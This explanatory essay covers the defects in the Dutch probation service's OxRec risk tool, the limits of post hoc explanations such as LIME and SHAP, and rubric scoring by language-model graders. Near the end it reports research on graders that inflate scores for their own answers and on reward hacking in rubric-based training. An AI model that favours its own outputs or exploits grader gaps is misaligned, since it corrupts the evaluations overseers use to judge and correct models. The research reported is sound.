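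The service also left out two of the original fifteen variables. One was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, for which the Dutch validation study had no data. The software treated everyone as free of it, so the estimates were too low for people who had such an illness. An officer who knew about the illness could not enter it.

The other was migration background, which the service removed because using it would have discriminated directly on ethnic grounds. Everyone instead received 30.75 percent of the value for a migration background, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. This is a reasonable way to get a group's average right, but it shifts every individual's estimate. The inspectorate points out that the values in a regression depend on each other, so the proper way to remove a variable is to refit the model without it.

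Even with correct software, the formula was a poor fit for Dutch probation. Its developers had fitted it to 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but the Dutch service also applied it to suspects and people with community sentences. Eleven of the thirteen variables were defined differently in the Netherlands. For example, having a job meant paid work in the Swedish data, but Dutch officers also counted volunteering and caring for children. In the validation study of 15,401 Dutch people, the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The tool also greatly overstated risk in that study, so the developers lowered everyone's estimate by the same factor instead of fitting the model to Dutch data.

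### What the 21 percent measures

To estimate the effect of these faults, the inspectors listed every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the result for each twice, once with the published values and once as the probation software did, with the two variables missing.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
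| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average error where the risk was too low | 4.9 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Average error where the risk was too high | 6.2 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

Some errors for general reoffending exceeded 15 percentage points. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller because its formulas for detained and non-detained people differ less. None of the probabilities for either kind of reoffending was exactly right.

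According to the inspectorate's summary of the first column, OxRec would have given a different category, usually a higher one, in about 21 percent of cases. These cases are combinations of answers rather than real people, and the simulation counts a rare combination as often as a common one. Three of the four bands for time in detention cover six months or more, so long-term detainees, whose estimated risk the swap lowered, make up much of the list. The real cases include many suspects and people with community sentences, so overestimates may have been more common in practice than in the table, and may even have been the majority.

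The simulation also compares the software with the original formula, which includes migration background and which the service therefore could not lawfully have used. Part of the 21 percent comes from deliberately leaving out migration background, and fixing all three defects would not have removed it. The figure is good evidence that the defects were large enough to matter, but it is not an estimate of how many people got the wrong category.

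A better estimate may be possible. The inspectorate says the service could have refitted the model with the data it had collected since 2018. If those data include each person's thirteen answers, someone could run them through the correct formula and count how many categories change.

### From a wrong category to advice

The inspectorate's evidence suggests that OxRec influenced officers' judgements, although officials described it as a "mirror" in which officers could check them. In 2023 and 2024, officers used the tool about 43,500 times a year, and their final judgement matched its category 78 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would have occurred anyway. But officers saw the result immediately before entering their own judgement, and a training podcast told them that their judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also suggested that an officer who disagreed with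 a "low" result could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below "moderate" and adjust their judgement accordingly. A gap that small meant little, because the average errors were five or six points.

Of the five officers the inspectors interviewed, some said OxRec counted as much as their own assessment and could be decisive when they were unsure, while others stressed that they still had to give full reasons and could depart from it. An earlier study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that OxRec and criminal history most influenced the final judgement of general risk, and that OxRec most influenced the judgement of violent risk.

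The inspectorate did not examine whether wrong categories had led to wrong advice or sentences. The state secretary for justice wrote to parliament that nobody can establish this afterwards, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). When a member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of courts demonstrably punishing people too harshly because of an algorithm, the answer was no (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). That answer does not show that there were none, because nobody has a way to find such cases.

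The ministry and the service learned of the preliminary findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. According to *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), an earlier pause was not feasible because so many officers first needed new working arrangements. Officers now assess the risk without OxRec, and a second reader or a colleague reviews the advice (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, 2026).

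The service wants to bring OxRec back after a complete check of the software and a review of possible discrimination. The ministry expected to report on progress in autumn 2026. By early December there was no public sign of that report or of a restart.

### Arrests and convictions in place of crimes

All these tools share a problem of construct validity that correct software would not have fixed. Their makers want to predict crime, but they can only count the crimes that the authorities record. The Public Safety Assessment predicts new arrests. PATTERN counts arrests and returns to federal custody within three years, and a return may follow a breach of supervision rules without any new crime. OxRec's developers took their data on reoffending from Swedish crime registers. The health score that predicted costs had the same kind of problem.

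Suppose 30 percent of the people in each of two districts commit another offence within two years. Police catch 60 percent of these offenders in the first district and 40 percent in the second, so the recorded reoffending rates are 18 and 12 percent. A tool that predicts the records perfectly will rate people in the first district as one and a half times as risky, and its estimates will all match later arrests. Inputs such as earlier arrests and convictions can add to the distortion because they depend on the same policing. A reader of the formula would see a positive weight for the first district, or for something associated with it, but could not tell how much of that weight came from conduct and how much from detection.

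*To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but arrests were concentrated in poorer neighbourhoods with mostly non-White residents. The gap is probably smaller for violence, because victims often report it. *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) argues that arrests for violent crime are a reasonably sound measure, since victim surveys show similar differences between racial groups. Category names should therefore specify the recorded event, as in "high risk of arrest for a violent offence", which can be tested. Readers may take "high risk" alone to refer to conduct rather than arrest.

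ProPublica and Northpointe both used new arrests as the outcome, so their dispute could not reveal a bias in the arrests themselves.

### Why nobody noticed for seven years

Publication exposed some of OxRec's weaknesses early. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out, from the list of variables alone, that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The service replied that the Dutch version did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister said the score selected people by socio-economic status. Neither explained why the score could not also stand in for ethnicity.

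The service also argued that the neighbourhood score changed the probability by only 0 to 2 percent on average. Such a small effect may be reassuring about the harm, but it also weakens the case for using the score. Under the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an agency may use a likely stand-in for race only if, among other conditions, it substantially improves the predictions. The inspectorate found that the service had never tested whether the neighbourhood score or income does so, and it considers the current use of both prohibited. The ministry has promised further research. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen's exchange, the state secretary also accepted the opposite concern, that leaving out factors associated with reoffending can make estimates less realistic.

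Information about the Swedish data, the changed definitions and the lower Dutch accuracy had also been published, but the service did not act on it.

The swapped formulas and the wrong value for drug misuse, by contrast, were errors in the software, not in the published formula. The validation study could not reveal them because it tested the formula on research data before the service began using its own program. Publication made them detectable because the inspectors could compare the code with the published formula. If the formula had been secret, an outsider who saw 0.512 in the code would have had no reason to think it wrong.

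In principle, a defence lawyer could have found the fault without the code. The report to the court stated the percentage, the client could supply most of the answers, and every percentage was wrong, so one careful calculation would have produced a different figure. But the lawyer would also have needed the neighbourhood score, the Dutch definitions, and knowledge of how the service handled the missing variables. Even then, the lawyer might have taken a difference of five points for their own mistake.

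Officers had little chance of noticing errors. They could not see the values behind the result, and an estimate of 34 percent looks as believable as one of 39. They often never learned whether the people they had assessed reoffended, and a wrong percentage usually still led to the right category. The inspectors found no defects in the software for the individual sex-offence scales, where every answer gives a whole number of points that officers can see. It is plausible that such a simple calculation is easier to program correctly and that staff would notice a mistake sooner.

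Nobody at the service was responsible for checking either. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that knowledge of the algorithms was scattered over three organisations, the software tests were inadequate, and nobody periodically compared the predictions with later reoffending. Such a comparison might well have exposed the swap, because the tool would have overstated the risk of people outside detention and understated that of detainees. The inspectors, who had the published formula and access to the code, began work in January 2025 and warned the service's directors in July.

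## Simple explanations fitted to a finished model

OxRec's readable formula computes the risk percentage that reaches the court. In many other systems, the readable layer only explains a decision that another model made. For example, a lender trains a black box, a model too complex for anyone to follow, then runs a separate program that summarises each decision as a short list of factors. Researchers call this summary a post hoc explanation. It looks much like the list of points lost on a scorecard, but every applicant would get the same decision without it.

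### Two ways to explain one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a simple formula to the black box's behaviour around a single case. The program makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for instance by deleting random words from a text, and has the black box score each copy. It then looks for the weighted sum s, with only a few terms, that minimises

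Σ π(z) × (h(z) − s(z))²

Here h is the black box, z is an altered copy of the original, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is a weight that shrinks as the distance D between them grows. The few weights in s are the explanation.

Simple explanations can expose a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94 percent of the time on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism group, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the data that would not help it elsewhere. But a weighted sum can't express every rule. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of important patches won't reveal that rule.

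*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. It calculates the shares with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

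Suppose a lender's black box gives applicants an average score of 500. An applicant with irregular deposits and a high card balance gets 400. Someone who knew only about her deposits would expect 460, and someone who knew only about her balance would expect 480.

| Order of revealing | Change from deposits | Change from card balance |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits first | 460 − 500 = −40 | 400 − 460 = −60 |
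| Card balance first | 400 − 480 = −80 | 480 − 500 = −20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −60 | −40 |

The two values add up to −100, exactly the difference between 400 and 500. With n inputs, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the expected output for someone who knows only the inputs in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i.

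Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when its contribution to the model's output rises. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes v as given, and that the choice of v also has consequences. In the example, the 480 came from combining her card balance with the deposits of applicants in general. One could instead use the deposits of people with similar balances, many of whom also have irregular deposits. The expected scores might then be 450 for her deposits alone and 430 for her balance alone, which would make the Shapley values −40 for deposits and −60 for balance. Her main reason for refusal would change from deposits to card balance, even though the model had not changed.

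Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", and the method adds nothing to a formula that is already a sum. If we treat the inputs of the loan formula as independent, each input's attribution is just the points the applicant gains or loses on it compared with an average applicant.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should use such explanations where the stakes are high. Her argument runs as follows:

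1. If an explanation always matched the black box, it would be equivalent to the black box, and one could use the explanation and discard the original. An explanation of a model that people still need must therefore sometimes be wrong.
2. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong for one case in ten. People who cannot tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the model.
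3. Even an explanation with matching outputs may use different inputs from the model.
4. For structured data with meaningful inputs, readable models are often as accurate as black boxes, so there is usually no need to accept these risks.

The first step is sound for an explanation meant to reproduce the model over many cases, and Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a full description of the model. The second step is weaker, because anyone who has the outputs of both the explanation and the model for a case can see whether they differ, and can at least discard explanations that don't match the model's decision.

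The third step describes an error that this comparison would miss. Rudin's example is ProPublica's COMPAS regression, which included race. A rule that predicts arrest from race could reproduce many of a tool's outputs even if the tool used only age and criminal history, because these are correlated with race. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would be badly misinformed about the tool's calculation. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

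Shapley values avoid the first step in a narrow sense, since they add up to the exact prediction, but they don't show what the model would do with different inputs. Suppose the black box would give 510 to someone with the refused applicant's card balance but regular deposits. Regular deposits would then raise her score by 110 points, although the attribution for deposits is −60. An applicant who wants to know what to change, which is roughly what the EU court had in mind in C-203/22, needs the 110-point figure.

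### Whether readable models are as accurate

Rudin's fourth step is a limited empirical claim. She calls it a myth that accuracy and readability *necessarily* conflict, and says she has not yet met a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. Her evidence includes a model with three rules about age and past crimes that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. The two-layer additive risk model supports her claim for home-equity loans. In a comment on Jessica's blog post *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, an analyst who estimates the fire risk of electric poles and wires also wrote that a simple logistic regression had performed just as well as tree ensembles.

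Other credit data give a different result. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) used 32,581 loan applications and found an AUC of 0.954 for an ensemble of five models, compared with 0.866 for logistic regression. In a test set with 1,422 defaults, the ensemble missed 364 of them and wrongly flagged 40 good borrowers, while logistic regression missed 473 and wrongly flagged 570. That difference is large enough to matter to a lender. But plain logistic regression gives each numeric input a single straight-line effect, and the paper did not test a scorecard with ranges or an additive model with curves, so some of the gap may come from choosing a weak readable model.

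Rudin also doubts that comparisons on a fixed dataset measure the right thing. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it. Benchmarks leave out that work, so they may understate what a readable model can achieve. But her account covers only one project, and a team with a black box can also clean its data, as the "Posting" example suggests.

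### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

In the most direct recent reply to Rudin, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measure how much of a model an explanation conveys. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to predict with it. For SHAP, they compute the attributions for a sample of training cases, sort each input's values into 20 ranges, and average the attributions in each range to get a curve for each input. To predict a new case, they read one value off each curve and add the values to a constant. They fit only that constant, so a good result can't come from a sophisticated second model.

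They tested the method on 13 real datasets with four types of black box and 20 random splits into training and test data. Eight of the datasets involve classification and so have an AUC:

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model with curves, fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Built from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

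Selbæk and Hammer conclude that one can keep the black box's accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would have shown. They also tested the method by shuffling the values along each SHAP curve. This made the predictor worse at reproducing the black box than a constant guess, so the curves must carry information.

The eight datasets cover topics such as tumours, diabetes, spam and wine quality, and none concerns lending or crime. Selbæk and Hammer left out a well-known credit dataset because most of its columns are yes-or-no values, for which a curve is uninformative. The rebuilt predictor is additive, so it cannot show how two inputs interact.

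The small gap in AUC is weak evidence about any single decision, because AUC is an average over pairs and two predictors with similar values can make their mistakes on different people. How closely the rebuilt predictor matches the black box's own outputs is more relevant. Over all 13 datasets its R² was 0.798, so it missed about a fifth of the variation. If a lender's scores had a standard deviation of 50 points and the same R² applied, the typical error would be about 50 × √0.202 ≈ 22 points. The rebuilt predictor could easily put an applicant who scored 490 above a cut-off of 500. An individual set of Shapley values would still add up to her 490, but any joint effect would be divided among the inputs. In the earlier example, deposits and card balance lower the score by 40 and 20 points when revealed first, and the remaining 40 points come from the combination. Shapley values split those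 40 points equally, so the applicant sees −60 and −40 and can't tell that the combination mattered.

The results can also support Rudin. The additive model did slightly better than the predictor built from SHAP, and its curves determine all its decisions. A lender satisfied with what the SHAP curves show could use the additive model instead and lose 0.017 in AUC. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use, and Selbæk and Hammer accept that measuring fidelity does not settle questions of auditability or of how people can contest a decision.

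### When the reasons differ

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

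The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on several datasets, including COMPAS and German credit data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which have seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which have 20 inputs. On photographs, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered. In 86 percent of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either resolved disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

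Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the output changes near one case, while SHAP compares the case with an average. But a refused applicant gets one list of main reasons, and the lender's choice of method can determine what is on it. In Pratama and Tseng's credit data, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall, yet the input LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. *XALIGN* (2026) recommends treating such differences as uncertainty. In its credit example, three methods agree about loan duration and loan amount but only partly about age. The advice is sensible, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the methods are right, because engineers can train for it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows.

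Preparing the data differently can have a similar effect. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, sorted ages into ranges and kept the classifier fixed. Across six test conditions, 45 to 94 percent of cases kept the same predicted class but had a large change in their SHAP attributions. The overall ranking of the inputs barely changed, so the instability mainly affects explanations of individual cases.

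An attribution can also describe the model accurately and still mislead the applicant. One input in Pratama and Tseng's data is the lender's own loan grade, which they take to reflect the interest rate and credit history. Their ensemble relied heavily on the grade, and a previous default ranked sixteenth of the 17 inputs. A letter based on these attributions would not mention the default, even if it had lowered the grade. The applicant would be given an intermediate estimate without the reasons behind it, as with the reason code "external risk estimate too low".

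Some designers add another layer by having a language model turn the attributions into prose. In one case that Pratama and Tseng checked, the text said that the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture counted against her, although the attributions showed all three in her favour. It also omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. The text was fluent and gave a loan officer no hint of these errors. This is a single case with a small language model, and current models would probably be more reliable at reporting whether each factor counted for or against the applicant. Krishna and colleagues review earlier research showing that explanations can also be made to look acceptable when the model is not.

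### Whether people notice a readable model's errors

Using a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one, as Rudin recommends, doesn't ensure that its users will catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version used only floor area and the number of bathrooms. Others saw the same predictions without the formula.

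People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow the model any more closely when it was right, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because each bathroom added $350,000. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw none.

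The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and a warning that the apartment was unusual essentially removed it in the fourth. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment. Their participants were members of the public working with one kind of model, so experts might behave differently. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found that people with a transparent model and people with a black box made prediction errors of similar size, which suggests that a visible formula often makes little difference.

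Readable concepts have done somewhat better. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 people to identify fraudulent emails or tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and for those who had a model's help, two of the model's predictions were wrong. On the emails that the model misjudged, people who saw its concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only its answer.

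In the bird task, some participants could also change the concepts and watch the prediction update. They changed 33 percent of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5 percent of those it had got right. About a third of these participants never changed any concepts. The rest were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for people who saw only the model's answer. This comparison may overstate the design's benefit, because people who used the controls may have been more careful anyway. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that excluding the same kind of participant made no difference in the email task.

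The contrast with the apartments probably arises because people can check a concept against the case. Anyone can look at the bird and see whether its chest is striped, but nothing in an apartment shows whether a bathroom is worth $350,000. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) offers a similar explanation for a study about cars, in which details of how a system reached its advice gave people no further evidence about the car. Explanations of a black box can have the same weakness. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians in which using a biased model with explanations made diagnoses 9.1 percentage points less accurate. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

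The apartment experiments also show a benefit of readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would overprice because they had read its weights. An auditor has reason to look for such cases, unlike the participants, who were pricing ten ordinary apartments.

### Computing a decision and describing it

If a readable layer computes the decision, an auditor can run a real case through it and compare the result with what the system returned. If the two differ, the system did not apply the published rule, as happened with OxRec. The auditor can also read the weights, work out which cases the rule will handle badly, and know that the system will mishandle them the same way.

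When the layer only describes the decision, the same steps test the program that produces the explanation. An auditor who repeats the SHAP calculation and gets −60 for deposits has confirmed that the program ran correctly with those settings. If the rebuilt score is 512 but the black box returned 490, the applicant is still refused, and the difference may come from the explanation rather than the model. To find out how the model treats regular deposits, the auditor must have access to the model and run it on altered records. The explanation can help the auditor choose which records to alter, much as LIME drew attention to "Posting".

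A two-stage system can contain both kinds of layer. The original loan formula computes the score the lender uses to refuse the applicant, so changing an input changes that score. The statement that irregular deposits account for 40 of her lost points comes from an attribution method applied to the upstream model. The lender could delete that statement, or replace it with another method's result, and her estimate would still be 0.4.

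## Rubric scores added up from language-model grades

To make a rubric, people or language models write criteria for a good answer and give each one points. A language model, the grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score is a weighted sum of these decisions. The grader is the upstream model, its grades are the intermediate estimates, and the sum is the final layer. Each grade is described by a full sentence, whereas the upstream model's estimate in the loan formula has a two-word name.

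Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

score = (points for good features present + points for mistakes avoided) / (all points, ignoring signs)

Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot what to take for a headache. The chatbot recommends paracetamol and advises urgent care for a stiff neck.

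| Criterion | Points | Correct grade | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a common painkiller | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Gives both a stiff neck and a sudden, severe headache as reasons for urgent care | +3 | Not met | 0 |
| Recommends antibiotics | −2 | Not met | 2 |

The score is 7/10 = 0.7. If the grader wrongly accepts the stiff neck alone for the second criterion, the score rises to 1.0. If it instead misreads a passing remark as a recommendation of antibiotics, the score falls to 0.5. Anyone can do this arithmetic, but they have to read the chatbot's answer to find out which score is right.

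OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies this design to medical conversations. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. The grader does not see the points.

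### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use such scores in reinforcement learning, where a model is trained to produce answers that earn a higher numerical reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version from OpenAI. The researchers broke a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A grader estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer, and a linear formula combined 18 to 23 such features. The researchers fitted the formula's weights to artificial answers that they had ranked according to the policy.

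The formula was only part of the reward:

total reward = score from an ordinary reward model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here each φ is a feature and each w its weight. A reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer, so the readable sum adjusted an opaque number. The method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety ratings. The graders' average accuracy on 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand ranged from 44 percent for the smallest grader to 94 percent for the largest. Even the 94 percent may be too high, because the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same answers.

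In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer. They labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and set the weights for the sum by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. Training on the overall rating gave the best results, but although a developer who uses it can still read the criteria, they can't see how the grader combined them. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed sums as more interpretable but sometimes brittle, and leave the choice to practitioners.

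### Named qualities with visible weights

Some reward models score general qualities, such as helpfulness or honesty, instead of criteria written for one question. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, predicts scores for 19 qualities and adds them up with weights that are never negative and sum to one. A second neural network sets the weights for each prompt, so safety can count for more in a question about weapons than in one about algebra. A reader can see the 19 weights for any prompt and repeat the sum, but can't see why safety got, say, 0.4 rather than 0.2. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the conventional model it was built on scored 83.6, so the visible structure did not reduce accuracy there.

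Most of the 19 scores rose with an answer's length, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each. They chose the multiple that removed the correlation on one reference dataset, and the correlation may return on other data. The "helpfulness" score that enters the sum is therefore the original helpfulness score minus a multiple of the verbosity score.

Training labels can also measure more than their names suggest. *HelpSteer2* (2024) is a dataset of human ratings for training reward models. Its guidelines give the top mark for correctness only if no necessary details are missing, so an answer with no false statements can lose marks for being incomplete.

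*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) tests the names of scores by damaging one quality of an answer at a time. A language model edited 200 good answers to make them less clear, less accurate and so on, and a reward model with five named scores rated the results. Each score generally responded to its own kind of damage. But making answers less clear lowered the compliance score by 0.858, almost as much as the clarity score, which fell by 0.929. Unclear answers may follow instructions less well, or the compliance score may partly measure clarity, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. In *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026), a language model names each part after training by summarising the examples that rank highest on it. One part's name described a preference for blunt, sardonic humour over polite replies. Such names need the same checks as names for features inside language models.

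### Agreement with experts

HealthBench compared its grader with physicians using macro F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms. Macro F1 is more informative than plain accuracy here because 77 percent of the physicians' grades were "met". A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77 percent of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

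*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the original grader, GPT-4.1, reached 0.709. Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases, so no grader could match them all. A physician's general leniency explained 2.4 percent of the variation in grades, and the criterion explained 15.8 percent. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Better-written cases might therefore remove some of the disagreement.

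Newer comparisons with physicians have mixed results. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 for agreement with individual physicians, compared with 0.672 for physicians with one another. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which used a much smaller set of 52 cases, reported 0.667 to 0.674 for graders and 0.728 for physicians. Good graders seem to agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

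The graders still aren't interchangeable. Gemma's macro F1 is almost the same as GPT-4.1's, but the comparison with physicians covers only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations. *MeditronFO* compared the two graders' scores for one model, gpt-oss-120b, and found Gemma more lenient on the criteria written for single conversations, which make up nearly all of the 48,562 criteria. The difference varied with the type of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not make the scores comparable.

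Agreement also depends on the task and on who wrote the answers. For software specifications, *SLR-Eval* (2026) found that a single language-model grade matched a human reviewer's on 89.9 percent of criteria, while two human reviewers matched each other on 89.6 percent. In German law, *BenGER* (2026) compared a grader with one expert and found that the grader could stand in for a reviewer on solutions written by people but not on those written by language models. A developer who checks a grader on human answers and then uses it to score a chatbot may get grades much less reliable than the check suggested.

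### Shared errors, wording and self-preference

Using several graders removes some mistakes, but the graders share many others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, with language models from three companies. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if their errors had been independent. On one set of long answers, none of the graders differed significantly in accuracy from a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer.

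Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording made graders agree more with one another but not more with people. Graders match people better on criteria that people can verify. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), graders agreed with people 88 percent as much as people agreed with one another on a question of task quality, but only 58 and 66 percent as much on two more subjective questions.

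Some graders' verdicts change little when a criterion's meaning changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the conversations unchanged, so every verdict should have flipped. Only 16.8 percent flipped in the pairs with Gemma and 32.2 percent in those with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked a sample, faulty reversals may explain some of the verdicts that didn't flip. Scores can also shift when a rubric's meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and paraphrased rubrics, and scores tended to shift more in methods that give the grader the raw text than in those that first convert it to a fixed specification.

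Some graders also favour their own answers. Pombal and colleagues measured how often graders marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. On programming tests, where running the code shows the right grade, GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. They then compared programs of similar difficulty, in case GPT-5's failures were harder to spot, and the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many out of 100, relative to a panel of other models. The Llama models showed no such preference.

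Those models are more than a year old, but the bias has not gone away. In November 2026, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reported that every grader it tested on medical questions ranked its own answers higher than outside graders did, with or without a rubric. Hiding which model wrote an answer made little difference.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A perfect grader can still produce a misleading score if the rubric leaves something out. None of the three criteria in the headache example mentions the dose, so a chatbot that recommended a hundred times the safe amount of paracetamol would still score 0.7.

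In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took medical answers from a language model, inserted one error into each, and scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and judged in 80.3 percent of their reviews that the error could change diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench and two similar benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. The chance that the original scored higher, with ties counting half, was 0.599 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench. Two other graders also produced mostly ties, so the main cause was probably missing criteria rather than poor grading.

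Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, although clinicians agreed that these errors matter. Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped. The criterion for invented evidence caught 90.6 percent of the planted cases, but it often flagged real studies too, especially recent ones. Farrow and colleagues also had a program search for evidence on each claim in 380 answers whose planted errors had left the score unchanged. It flagged the error in about 78 percent of them. It also flagged claims in 55.3 percent of the original answers, and nobody had checked whether those claims were wrong.

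### What training exploits

An occasional wrong grade does limited damage in an evaluation but can do more in training, because training rewards the model for whatever the grader accepts, and the model then produces more of it.

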